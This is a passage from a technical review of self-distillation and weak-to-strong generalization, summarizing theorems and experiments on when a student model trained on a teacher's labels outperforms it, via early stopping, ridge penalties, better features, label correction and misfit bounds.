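The same mismatch between what teacher and student know can make reasoning worse. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that mathematics performance fell by up to 40% across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trace the losses to fewer expressions of uncertainty, such as "wait" or "perhaps".

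A teacher that has been given the solution doesn't need to express uncertainty, so it assigns a low probability to words such as "wait". The student learns to omit these words without having the solution. But models often use "wait" when they begin to check and correct a step, so the student's answers become shorter and its mistakes go uncorrected. In controlled experiments, Kim, Luo and colleagues found that richer context suppressed expressions of uncertainty more. Accuracy then rose quickly on problems like those in training if the training problems covered a narrow range, but it fell on unfamiliar problems.

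This may also explain why Adhinarta and colleagues' thinking teachers did best without a solution, although they did not test that explanation. Their SDPO results show the same split between familiar and unfamiliar problems. Training with SDPO on any one of four sciences lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while reinforcement learning raised it slightly.

### Which classical explanations carry over

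Label correction has the clearest counterpart in language models. Taking a model's most common or most likely answer removes scattered mistakes, much as retraining on an image teacher's top class does, and it fails in the same circumstances. Chen and colleagues examined 9,218 problems on which Qwen3-4B often contradicted itself. In 28% of them, no answer appeared in at least half of the model's attempts, and in the rest, the most common answer was wrong 31% of the time. Training on those wrong answers would make the model repeat them more consistently. Label correction also can't explain the gain from gibberish programs, because most of them contained no answer to correct.

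The idea that soft labels carry extra information fits OPSD, where the student sees the teacher's probabilities for many tokens at each position. That idea is not needed to explain the code results, since those students trained on single sampled tokens. Shuffling solutions between problems is a different test from shuffling the probabilities of wrong classes. It leaves the soft labels intact, including whatever they convey about plausible alternatives, so it can't rule out that they help.

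The explanations based on repeated shrinkage and label mixing assume a fixed kernel and squared error, and none of these experiments measures the kernel's eigendirections or any equivalent. Truncation resembles shrinkage in that it removes weak alternatives and keeps strong ones, but it acts on tokens within one distribution rather than on patterns across the training set. The language model of Kim, Kotha and colleagues, which needed real text alongside its teacher's samples, is still a better test case for the mixing theory.

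Features the teacher missed are unlikely to explain the improvement when the student starts from the teacher's final weights, because the student has no separately learned features to add. That theory could still apply to two language models trained from different random weights. The flatter-minima explanation is untested here, because the papers on code and reasoning compare accuracy, answer length, token probabilities and gradients, but not the curvature of the loss.

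## Smaller teachers: regularization and early stopping

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a more capable student outperforms the teacher that labelled its training data. It resembles self-distillation, except that the teacher is weaker than the student from the start, for example because it has fewer neurons or less useful features.

Burns and colleagues introduced the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people. According to *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on a task with correct labels, used it to label more examples, and then fine-tuned the much larger GPT-4 on those labeled examples. In some settings, GPT-4 outperformed its teacher, GPT-2. One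 measure of success is the performance gap recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, its student 70%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. Burns and colleagues found much larger gains when they updated the student's features than when they trained only a final linear layer. Later studies have applied the idea to vision models and to training data in which the weak model writes out its reasoning.

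A weaker teacher may be unable to represent the correct answer, however much data it has. The student may also have useful features learned from other data, in which case the teacher's labels are not its only source of information about the task, and a gain is less puzzling than in self-distillation. In the simplest theories, however, the student has no such knowledge, and its whole advantage comes from copying only some parts of the teacher's predictions.

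### Stopping before the student copies the mistakes

Suppose the student is flexible enough to reproduce its teacher exactly. It starts from zero and trains on the teacher's predictions by gradient flow. By time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−dt) of the predictions' component in a direction with eigenvalue d.

Suppose the labels contain a correct signal of size 1 in a direction with eigenvalue 1, and a mistake with variance 0.1 in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the signal and 4.9% of the mistake. The mistake adds 0.1 × 0.049², or 0.00024, to the student's squared error, and the unlearned signal adds 0.00005. The total is about 0.0003, compared with 0.1 for the teacher.

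The table shows other stopping times. In the last column, the labels are the same, but their part in the weak direction is true signal, so the teacher's error is zero.

| Training time | Strong direction learned | Weak direction learned | Student's error if the weak part is a mistake | Student's error if it is signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 1.0% | 0.135 | 0.233 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 4.9% | 0.0003 | 0.091 |
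| 50 | 100% | 39.3% | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| 500 | 100% | 99.3% | 0.099 | 0.000 |

The best time to stop is about 5 if the weak part is a mistake, but training should continue indefinitely if it is signal. The labels are the same in both cases, so the student's training can't distinguish between them. Early stopping therefore helps only if the teacher's mistakes lie mostly in directions that the student learns slowly.

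### Why a narrow network makes mistakes in weak directions

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can beat its smaller teacher even in a very simple kind of network, so the gain doesn't require a student like GPT-4. A random feature network has two layers. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine its neurons into an output. The teacher has far fewer neurons than the student. It trains on unlimited correct labels, so its errors come only from having too few neurons.

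Each random neuron responds to many patterns at once. With only a few neurons, the teacher can't produce the right pattern without also producing some unwanted ones. Suppose the target has size 1 and the teacher's squared error is 0.1. The error of a least-squares fit is at right angles to the fit itself, which has two consequences:

- The teacher's prediction contains 0.9 of the target. The missing 0.1 contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared error.
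- The rest of the prediction consists of unwanted patterns, which contribute the other 0.09.

If the target is a strong direction for the student and the unwanted patterns are weak ones, a student that stops training early enough can learn the 0.9 and almost none of the unwanted patterns. Its error is then close to 0.01, the square of the teacher's error. With the eigenvalues from the previous example and t = 5, the student's error is 0.0115.

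A student of this kind can't do much better. It multiplies every part of the teacher's prediction by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can't restore the part of the target that the teacher left out. Medvedev and colleagues prove that its error is at least ¾ of the square of the teacher's. The bound follows from geometry. If every factor is between 0 and 1, the student's prediction lies inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher's prediction. For a teacher with error L, the point in this ball closest to the target has an error of

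¼ · [√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L)]²

which is never below ¾L². The argument requires the teacher to be the best possible fit for its features. A badly trained teacher leaves more room for improvement.

### When the student's error is the square of the teacher's

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out when the student reaches this limit. They start with a formula for the teacher's error. Let dₖ be the eigenvalues of the infinitely wide network and θₖ the amount of the target in each direction. A teacher with m neurons then has an error of about

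Σₖ ν/(dₖ + ν) · θₖ²

where ν is the number for which the sum of dₖ/(dₖ + ν) over all directions equals m. In effect, ν acts as a ridge penalty, and more neurons mean a smaller ν.

The student's error has two parts. The squared bias multiplies each θₖ² by

[(ν + dₖe^(−dₖt))/(dₖ + ν)]²

which starts at 1 and falls towards the square of ν/(dₖ + ν), the fraction in the teacher's error. The variance comes from the unwanted patterns. It starts at zero and grows as the student copies them. If training never stops, the two parts add up to exactly the teacher's error.

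Quadratic improvement requires a time at which the bias has nearly finished falling and the variance is still tiny. To find out when such a time exists, Oliveira and Paquette consider ReLU neurons and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in D dimensions. The eigendirections are then spherical harmonics, which play the same role on a sphere as sine waves on a line. Harmonics of higher degree vary more rapidly. Up to constant factors, there are Dᵏ harmonics of degree k, and the student needs D^(k+1) units of time to learn them.

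Their theorem gives the following conditions for a target that consists of a single harmonic of degree k:

1. The degree is one that the network can learn. For ReLU, this means 1 or an even number.
2. The teacher has D^α neurons with α greater than k, so it has more neurons than there are harmonics of that degree.
3. The student stops after it has learned degree k, but before it gets halfway from there to degree α, where the teacher's capacity runs out.

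The teacher's error is then proportional to D^(−(α−k)), and the student's is proportional to the square of that. With 100 dimensions (D = 100), a target of degree 2 (k = 2) and a million neurons (α = 3), the teacher's error is 0.01 and the student's is 0.0001, ignoring constant factors.

A much larger teacher with α = 7 shows how the result depends on the stopping time. Its own error is proportional to D⁻⁵.

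| Highest degree learned before stopping | Student's error is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (it has not learned the target) |
| 2 or 4 | D⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | D⁻⁷ |
| 8 or more | D⁻⁵ (it has copied the teacher's mistakes) |

The window is wide here because the teacher has far more neurons than it needs for the target. Its remaining errors are concentrated in harmonics of about degree 7, close to the limit of its capacity, and the student learns these harmonics much later than the target.

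These are theorems about the approximate formulas above. They carry over to real ReLU networks only if the random features behave like Gaussian ones in high dimensions, which Oliveira and Paquette assume but don't prove. Their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 dimensions match the formulas closely. Oliveira and Paquette also assume an infinitely wide student with unlimited inputs, although they expect a large enough finite student to behave similarly.

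### Students that make up for a weak penalty

In practice, teachers also make mistakes because they train on limited, noisy data. Moniri and Hassani study this case in ridge regression. The teacher fits noisy labels with penalty λ_T, then labels fresh inputs. The student trains only on the teacher's labels for these inputs, with penalty λ_S. The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the true coefficients have no preferred direction.

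In their analysis, the student can beat the teacher only if the teacher's penalty, λ_T, is below its best value. If it is, and the student has more examples than features, every student penalty λ_S from zero up to some limit gives the student a lower error than the teacher. If the student has fewer examples than features, its inputs don't cover every direction, so it loses part of the signal. It then beats the teacher only if λ_T is far enough below its best value, and only for a limited range of λ_S.

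For example, suppose there are 500 features, 2,000 examples for each model, noise of variance 1, and true coefficients whose squares add up to 1. By their formulas, a teacher with almost no penalty has an error of 0.333 above the unavoidable noise, and its best student has an error of 0.263. Tuning the teacher would have been better, since a teacher with the best penalty has an error of 0.236. The student still removes almost three quarters of the error that bad tuning added.

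This result is close to the earlier ones for a teacher and student of the same size. The two models have identical features, so only the choice of penalty can make one stronger than the other. The result explains how a student can outperform a badly trained teacher, but it explains little about the benefit of a larger model.

### Faster improvement with more data

A student's advantage over a poorly tuned teacher can grow without limit as the data increase. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, compare scaling laws, which describe how fast an error falls as the number of examples n grows. Both models use random features and a ridge penalty, and the teacher trains on n noisy examples.

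A rough calculation shows how the two scaling laws can differ. Suppose the squared amount of the target in the k-th strongest direction is 1/k³, and the noise has variance 1. A model that fits the K strongest directions using n examples has an error of about K/n from noise, plus about 1/(2K²) from the signal it misses. A teacher with many features and almost no penalty fits nearly as many directions as it has examples, so its error from noise stays near 1 however large n becomes. A penalty could limit its student to 10 directions when n is 1,000, for an error of about 0.01 + 0.005. With a million examples, the student could keep 100 directions, which would cut its error by a factor of 100, to about 0.0001 + 0.00005.

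Wu and colleagues prove that, in some cases, the student's error falls at the best rate any method can achieve, even though the teacher's error doesn't fall at all. For this, the student needs enough teacher-labelled inputs and the right penalty or width. In simulations with 20,000 directions, the measured errors closely followed the predicted rates.

The improvement requires the student to fit fewer directions than its teacher. If the student has unlimited labelled inputs, its penalty no longer matters, so it can fit fewer directions only by having fewer features. In that case the smaller model has the better scaling law, which is the opposite of what "weak-to-strong" suggests.

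A wider student can improve the scaling law when the teacher's error comes mainly from its limited width rather than noise. This works even with clean labels, if most of the target lies in strong directions. The cause is probably the same as in the networks of Medvedev and colleagues, where the student leaves out patterns that the teacher produced only because it had too few neurons.

If the teacher has the best possible width and penalty, no student trained only on its labels can improve the scaling law. This agrees with Moniri and Hassani's result for a well-tuned teacher. A student could still have a somewhat lower error, because a scaling law doesn't include constant factors.

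An earlier paper, *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz and colleagues, 2024), studied linear regression without a ridge penalty and reached a more pessimistic conclusion about scaling laws. As Wu and colleagues summarize it, training on a teacher's labels can give the student a lower error than training on clean labels would, but it doesn't improve the scaling law. The lower error is surprising because the clean labels are the correct answers. One possible reason is that a student with more features than examples can't learn the contributions of all its features. The contributions of weak features then act much like noise in its labels, and a teacher that ignores those features removes that noise. Wu and colleagues attribute the improved scaling law in the later result to regularization and to having more features than the data require.

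### Students with better features

A student can beat even a perfectly tuned teacher if the student's features suit the task. Moniri and Hassani represent such features with a second kind of ridge regression, in which the student's penalty is much weaker along one direction. They assume the student found this direction during earlier training on related tasks, and they measure its alignment with the true coefficients on a scale from 0 to 1.

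The table shows the student's lowest possible error above noise under their formulas, for the same 500 features and 2,000 examples. The teacher now uses the best penalty and has an error of 0.236.

| Alignment | Best student's error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 |
| 0.68 | 0.225 |
| 0.89 | 0.173 |
| 0.98 | 0.089 |

With no alignment, the student can at best match the teacher, by copying it exactly. With an alignment of 0.98, it removes more than 60% of the teacher's error. It can heavily penalize almost every direction, which eliminates most of the teacher's noise but little of the signal. When the features have equal variance, an ordinary ridge penalty can't do this because it treats signal and noise alike.

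Unlike making up for a weak penalty, this mechanism relies on the student contributing information that neither the teacher nor its labels had. An alignment of 0.98 means that the student already has the true coefficients almost exactly, apart from their overall size and sign, so it needs the labels for little besides those two things. The simulations match the formulas, but Moniri and Hassani chose the alignment themselves. Their model doesn't show how well the features of a real pretrained network would align with a new task.

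In *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), Dong and colleagues consider students whose features are simpler than the teacher's and different from them. They measure simplicity by intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions a model needs for the task. For example, a student might identify the brand of a car from its logo, while the teacher relies on the car's overall design, which takes many more features to describe. Noise in the teacher's training labels causes it to make errors related to the design. These errors have almost nothing to do with the logo, so they act like random label noise in the student's training and average out over enough photographs.

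Suppose the teacher uses 100 directions and learns from 1,000 examples with noise of variance 1. Noise then adds about 100/1,000 = 0.1 to its error. The student uses 10 directions, 5 of which the teacher also uses, and trains on 10,000 examples that the teacher labelled.

- In the 5 shared directions, the student copies the teacher's errors, which add 5/1,000 = 0.005 to its own error.
- The teacher's other errors act as label noise with variance 0.095. The student has 10 directions and 10,000 examples, so this noise adds only 0.095 × 10/10,000, or about 0.0001.

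The student's total is 0.0051, about a twentieth of the teacher's. If all 10 of the student's directions were among the teacher's, its total would be 0.01, and more labelled photographs wouldn't reduce it. So using simpler features lowers the total on its own, and using features that differ from the teacher's lowers it further.

Dong and colleagues assume that both models could represent the correct answer almost perfectly with enough data. Under this assumption, nearly all of the teacher's error comes from noise.

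A third model by Moniri and Hassani does include something the teacher can't learn. The target is the sum of an easy function and a hard one, each depending on a different direction of the input. They compare this to conversing in an unfamiliar language, which requires both vocabulary and logical reasoning. Vocabulary is easy to learn but specific to the language, while reasoning is hard to learn but useful in many tasks. The teacher starts from random weights and takes a single gradient step on its first layer, which teaches it the easy direction but not the hard one. The student has already learned the hard direction in pretraining. After one step on the teacher's labels, its weights respond to both.

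Unlike the other theorems in this section, this one covers features that change during training. But it shows only that the student's weights line up with both directions, and doesn't compare the two models' errors on new data. Moniri and Hassani also note that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard direction, so early stopping may help here by protecting what the student already knows, as well as by keeping out the teacher's mistakes.

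### Signal the teacher cannot represent

A student without such prior knowledge has to get all of its signal from the labels. Oliveira and Paquette study a case where part of the target is beyond the teacher's capacity. The target is mostly a harmonic of degree 2, with a small degree-4 component whose squared size is proportional to 1/D. The teacher has D³ neurons, enough for degree 2 but not for degree 4.

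The teacher's mistakes on the degree-2 part contribute an error proportional to 1/D, and the student can remove almost all of it by stopping early. But the missing degree-4 part also contributes an error of about 1/D, which remains at every stopping time. The best student therefore improves on its teacher by at most a constant factor, however many dimensions there are. The teacher's error goes to zero as D grows, so a low teacher error doesn't guarantee a large improvement. The size of the improvement depends on whether the teacher can represent every part of the target.

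Even when the teacher can learn every component of the target, the components may require different stopping times. In a second example, the teacher has D⁵ neurons and can learn both degrees, but the degree-4 component is now much smaller, with a squared size proportional to D⁻⁵. Either component alone would allow quadratic improvement, but together they force a compromise. By the time the student has learned the degree-4 signal, it has also copied degree-4 mistakes that the teacher made on the much larger degree-2 component. The teacher's error is proportional to D⁻³ and the best student's to D⁻⁵, whereas quadratic improvement would give D⁻⁶. With 100 dimensions, the best student's error is therefore about 100 times larger than it would be with quadratic improvement, ignoring constants.

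The student still improves greatly in this second example. Oliveira and Paquette prove that whenever the teacher has more than enough neurons for every part of the target, there is a range of stopping times at which the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by a factor that is a power of D.

A ridge penalty, early stopping and a narrower student all work by reducing parts of the teacher's predictions. They can remove variance caused by noisy labels or by a narrow network's random features, as long as that variance lies mostly in directions that contain little signal. They can't supply signal the teacher never learned, and they also remove correct signal that lies in the same weak directions as the mistakes. In Moniri and Hassani's model of easy and hard functions, the student can go beyond what its teacher could represent only because it had already learned the hard part elsewhere.

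## Smaller teachers: features, soft labels and shared errors

According to the theory of missed features, a student learns features from its teacher that it would have missed on its own, so a much smaller teacher should help less. In the two-view model, one independent teacher of the same size halves the student's error. By the same calculation, a small teacher that had learned a feature for only a fifth of the classes would reduce the error by only a tenth, even if its mistakes did no harm. But a student can also learn a feature that its teacher lacks, if that feature often appears alongside one the teacher can use.

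### Hard features next to easy ones

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this for networks that learn their own features. Each input has three patches, two with signals and one with noise, and belongs to one of two classes. An easy signal always looks the same within its class. A hard signal comes in two opposite forms, like a dog's tail that is sometimes lighter than the background and sometimes darker.

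The teacher is a linear network. A linear filter that gives a positive response to a light tail gives an equal negative response to a dark one, so the teacher can't use the hard signal. The student has ReLU neurons and can use different neurons for light and dark tails. With two neurons per class, it could classify every input correctly.

In one experiment, 40% of the inputs contain only easy signals, 30% only hard ones and 30% one of each. The teacher should get every input with an easy signal right and guess on the others, getting half of them right, for an accuracy of 85%. It scored 85.1%.

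The student trains only on the classes the teacher chooses. Half of the inputs with a hard signal also contain an easy one, and the teacher labels these correctly. It labels half of the others correctly by chance. Three quarters of the inputs with a hard signal therefore have the correct label, so the student can learn the signal from them even though the teacher never did.

Whether it does so depends on how many inputs the teacher labels and how long the student trains.

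| Inputs labelled by the teacher | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| 75 | It memorizes the noise, and test accuracy stays close to the teacher's |
| 2,000 | It ends up more accurate than the teacher |
| 20,000 | It is almost perfect early in training, then gets worse |

The theorems cover the first two outcomes and the early phase of the third. In them, the number of examples the student needs is proportional to 1/p², where p is the share of inputs with both signals, so halving p quadruples the number. With plenty of data, the student at some point early in training predicts the true label of every training input, including those the teacher got wrong.

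Oh and colleagues offer an explanation for the later decline but do not prove it. Once the student fits the correctly labelled inputs, the gradients from those inputs become small, and the mislabelled hard-only inputs start to dominate training and undo what the student had learned. In the experiment, the student's accuracy fell back to about the teacher's level. The theorems assume that inputs with both signals are much more common than hard-only ones, but the two were equally common in the experiment, so the mechanism seems to work somewhat beyond the conditions of the proof.

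The evidence from real images is weaker. Oh and colleagues paired handwritten digits that were both even or both odd, dimmed the digits 4 to 9 until they were barely visible, and surrounded each digit with noise. The teacher, a small network with one hidden layer, classified about 86% of the pairs correctly. Its student, a larger convolutional network, did 1.4 points worse than the teacher with 500 labelled pairs, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. This rise and fall matches the theory, but the students' accuracy varied by 1.2 to 4 points between runs, with only five runs for each number of labelled pairs.

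In the multi-view theorems, soft labels pass on features that the teacher has learned. Here the labels are hard, and the teacher only has to recognize something that often occurs together with the difficult feature, so the mechanism suits a small teacher much better. It fails if the two rarely occur together, because examples with the difficult feature then get labels that are right only half the time.

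### Features from pretraining

A large student may already have most of the features it needs, in which case the teacher's labels mainly have to indicate which ones matter. Burns and colleagues suspected this was why their students did better when training updated all their features. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a version of this idea for networks that learn to predict a reward, a number that scores a response.

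The reward is a sum of components, one for each task, and each component depends on a single direction in the input. In Moniri and Hassani's model of easy and hard functions, the student is given the exact direction of the hard function. Awano and Suzuki make the weaker assumption that pretraining has narrowed the target direction to an s-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The student must find the direction within that subspace with the help of a small teacher that specializes in the task.

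Pretraining spares the student from searching all d dimensions, so it needs about s^1.5 training steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the simulation, d is 1,024 and s is 128, which gives about 1,400 steps. By the same kind of estimate, training the teacher on true labels would take on the order of 100 million examples, although the simulated teacher was made by adding noise to the correct answer.

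The proof bounds the student's error in finding the target direction, but that bound is at least as large as the teacher's own error, so it doesn't show that the student becomes better than its teacher at the task. The student surpasses its teacher in another sense, because it learns the task while keeping its features for other tasks, which the teacher never had. In the simulation, the student's neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction (1 would be perfect), while its neurons for a second task stayed at about 1.0 with the correct direction for that task.

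When the same student trained on true labels instead, the neurons for the second task drifted towards the target direction and lost their original feature. However, the two setups differed in more than their labels. The inputs came mostly from the relevant subspace with the teacher but from all directions with the true labels, and the method transformed only the teacher's outputs before training on them. The theorem also covers only the first layer of the network, so it doesn't establish the accuracy of the final predictions.

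### Mislabelled examples with correct neighbours

A student can correct its teacher's labels without learning new features if it already treats similar inputs alike. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student can correct a teacher's mistakes this way. The theory of random label noise doesn't directly apply to these mistakes, because a teacher gives the same input the same wrong label every time.

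Every input has neighbours, such as the paraphrases of a sentence or all inputs within a certain distance in the student's representation. Suppose the teacher mislabels a review but labels its four neighbours correctly. If the student gives all five the same class, the correct class matches four of the teacher's labels, so fitting those labels as well as possible corrects the mistake.

To state this formally, take the examples of one class and let α, which must be below one half, be the share that the teacher mislabels. A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all its neighbours the same class. Now consider any sufficiently large set U of correctly labelled examples on which some possible student is both right and robust. The data satisfy expansion with constant c if, for every such U,

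(share of mislabelled examples with a neighbour in U) > c · (share of correctly labelled examples in U)

Let D be the share of examples on which the trained student disagrees with the teacher, and ρ the share on which it is not robust. If the share on which it does either is at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4, then

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2αρ/(1 − 2α)

For example, suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of the examples, c is 0.9, and the student is robust everywhere and disagrees with the teacher on 20% of the examples. The student's error is then at most 13%, 7 percentage points below the teacher's. With no expansion (c = 0), the bound would be 40%, the sum of the teacher's error and the disagreement. When the disagreement D equals the teacher's error α, as here, the bound is below the teacher's error only if c is above two thirds.

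The theorem also limits how closely a robust student can copy its teacher. A student that reproduced every teacher label in this example would have an error of 20%, which the bound allows only if the student is non-robust on more than a third of the examples. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students whose prediction on an example matches their predictions on most of its neighbours rather than all of them, which is more realistic for neural networks.

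A test of the theory used film reviews. The teacher was a rule that compared how often a review contained the words "incredible" and "horrible". The student was a linear classifier trained on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model. Each student error reported is the highest of five runs.

| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Bound for the student | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
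| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, as the measured values of c had suggested. On reviews the rule did not label, its error rates were only 16% and 29%. The bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem.

This evidence comes from one dataset with one very simple teacher. The values of c are also uncertain, because Lang and colleagues could not feasibly check every possible set U and had to use a heuristic to search for the worst one. Still, the theory correctly separated a case where correction works from one where it doesn't, which few theories of self-distillation have done on real data.

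*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) connects these conditions to easy and hard features. Inputs that contain both kinds of feature can provide the expansion that Lang and colleagues require. When the teacher mislabels an input that has only a hard feature, that input can have neighbours with the same hard feature and an easy one, which the teacher labels correctly.

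Zhao's grammar experiments offer indirect support, since the student fitted the more accurate labels first even though a model had made the errors. Training a second student on those labels, and on the first student's new labels for the remaining sentences, raised the score slightly further, from 78.1 to 78.6. But the teacher had 175 billion parameters and the student 220 million, so these results don't show what happens with a small teacher.

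### The gain and the misfit

Another way to rule out copying is to assume that the student can't represent the teacher's mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) shows that, under this assumption, the student's improvement over the teacher is at least as large as the average squared difference between their predictions, called the misfit.

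The student keeps its pretrained features fixed and learns only how to combine them. Let V be the set of functions it can produce this way. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. V is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V. This holds when the student trains only a final linear layer.
2. V contains the true function.
3. The student ends up at the function in V closest to the teacher's, as it would with unlimited data.

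Under these assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

The proof is geometric. The student is the point in V closest to the teacher. Because V is convex, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which are the misfit and the student's error.

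In a numerical example, each function is a pair of amounts, one for each of two directions. The truth is (1, 0) and the teacher's prediction is (0.9, 0.3), so the teacher's error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. If the student can represent only the first direction, the closest it can get to the teacher is (0.9, 0). The misfit is then 0.3² = 0.09, and the student's error is 0.1² = 0.01, which is exactly the teacher's error minus the misfit. The table compares this case with two others.

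| Directions the student can represent | Truth | Student | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Both | (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| First only | (1, 0.3) | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

In the second row, the student can represent the teacher's mistake and copies it, so there is no misfit and no gain. The third row violates the second assumption, because the student can't represent the truth. The misfit is the same as in the first row, but here it consists of correct signal the student has lost. A large misfit therefore indicates an improvement only if the student's features are good enough for the task.

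Charikar and colleagues observed this reversal when they swapped the weak and strong models in their simulations, and the misfit then matched the loss in accuracy instead of the gain. They also found that the larger model isn't always the stronger one. When they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the two-layer network learned better features than the eight-layer one, and the eight-layer student did worse than its two-layer teacher.

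A second theorem covers students that can only approximate the truth and that train on n examples. It adds error terms to the bound. Some of these shrink only as n^(−¼), so halving them takes 16 times as many examples.

In experiments on predicting the properties of molecules, the student had 12 layers and the teachers had two layers of various widths. The gain closely followed the misfit but was somewhat smaller than the exact theorem predicts. On one dataset, the widest teacher's error minus the misfit was 0.90, while its student's error was 1.07. The rule still identified the best of eight students, though using it requires some true labels to measure the teachers' errors.

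Charikar and colleagues' result covered only squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, and so to classification. The functions that a whole neural network can represent don't usually form a convex set, so they analyse weighted averages of k strong models for that case, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows.

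### Mistakes the student can reproduce

Both theorems depend on something that stops the student from fitting the teacher's mistakes. Suppose the small teacher mislabels every sarcastic review, and the student's representation places these reviews close together, far from all others. Each mislabelled review then has only mislabelled neighbours, so the student can copy every wrong label and still treat all neighbours alike. In this case c is zero, and Lang and colleagues' bound reduces to the teacher's own error.

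The misfit theorem fails for the same student. If one of the student's features detects sarcasm, a linear layer can reproduce the teacher's mistake exactly, as in the second row of the table. In either case, more examples labelled by this teacher don't help because they contain the same mistake.

Lang and colleagues give a simpler example. If the student of the word-counting rule sees only word counts, it can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative one on "horrible" and zero on every other word. It then agrees with the rule on every labelled review but learns nothing about the unlabelled ones.

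A more capable student can therefore be more likely to copy the teacher's mistakes, because it can represent more kinds of mistake. But better features can also help. If the student's representation groups reviews by the reviewer's opinion of the film, sarcastic reviews end up next to plainly negative ones, which the teacher labels correctly. The outcome depends on whether the student's features follow the true classes or the teacher's mistakes. Early stopping can still help a student that could reproduce the mistakes, if it learns them more slowly than the correct signal.

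### Soft labels from a weak teacher

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2020) reversed the usual direction of distillation by training large image classifiers on soft labels from smaller ones. The larger networks improved, and they also improved with poorly trained teachers that were far less accurate than they were. Yuan and colleagues concluded that much of the benefit of soft labels comes from smoothing rather than from information about which classes are similar.

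But their students also trained on the true labels, which makes a bad teacher much less harmful. Suppose a poor teacher assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 10% cat, 80% dog and 10% truck. In pure distillation, the student would learn to classify the photograph as a dog. With the true label included, at T = 1 and ξ = 0.1, the student's target is 91% cat, 8% dog and 1% truck. For any ξ below one half, the correct class keeps more than half of the target's probability, whatever the teacher predicts.

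The result therefore doesn't apply to weak-to-strong generalization, where the student sees only the teacher's labels. Uniform labels helped Mason-Williams and colleagues' students, but those students would likewise have learned nothing from them without the true labels.

Without true labels, soft labels can help only if the weak teacher's probabilities are reasonably close to the true ones. Part of this is calibration, which means that, for example, of the inputs the teacher gives a 70% probability of belonging to a class, 70% do belong to it. But calibration isn't enough, since a teacher that gives every input the same probabilities, equal to the overall share of each class, is perfectly calibrated but useless.

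A small teacher may still be well calibrated, since the deepest networks in Menon and colleagues' experiments were not the best at estimating probabilities. However, every teacher in those experiments was at least as deep as the student, so they don't cover a teacher weaker than its student.

In the data of Oh and colleagues, a calibrated teacher with no other information would give each class 50% on hard-only inputs, instead of choosing one and being wrong half the time. The student would then have no confident wrong labels to memorize. But if it fitted the soft labels exactly, it would also give 50% on these inputs. To do better than its teacher, it would still have to generalize from the inputs with both signals before it fitted the rest. Oh and colleagues use only hard labels, so it is an open question whether soft labels would improve their result.

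### Flatness and the remaining mechanisms

None of the flatness experiments described earlier tested how the teacher's size affects the student's minimum, so they provide no evidence that flatness explains gains from smaller teachers. In the setting of Charikar and colleagues, flatness can't explain the gains because, as in kernel regression, the Hessian doesn't depend on the labels.

The table lists the condition under which each mechanism could still work when the teacher is much smaller than the student and the student sees only the teacher's labels.

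| Mechanism | Works with a much smaller teacher if | Evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra shrinkage, including early stopping | The teacher's mistakes lie in directions the student shrinks or learns late | Proofs and simulations for ridge regression and random features | It also removes correct signal in those directions and can't add what the teacher missed |
| Mixing with original labels | Some true labels are available | Yuan and colleagues' image experiments | With only the teacher's labels, there is nothing to mix in |
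| Correction of wrong labels | Mislabelled inputs have correctly labelled neighbours that the student treats alike | The theorem of Lang and colleagues, and one of two classes of film reviews | Similar inputs all have the same wrong label |
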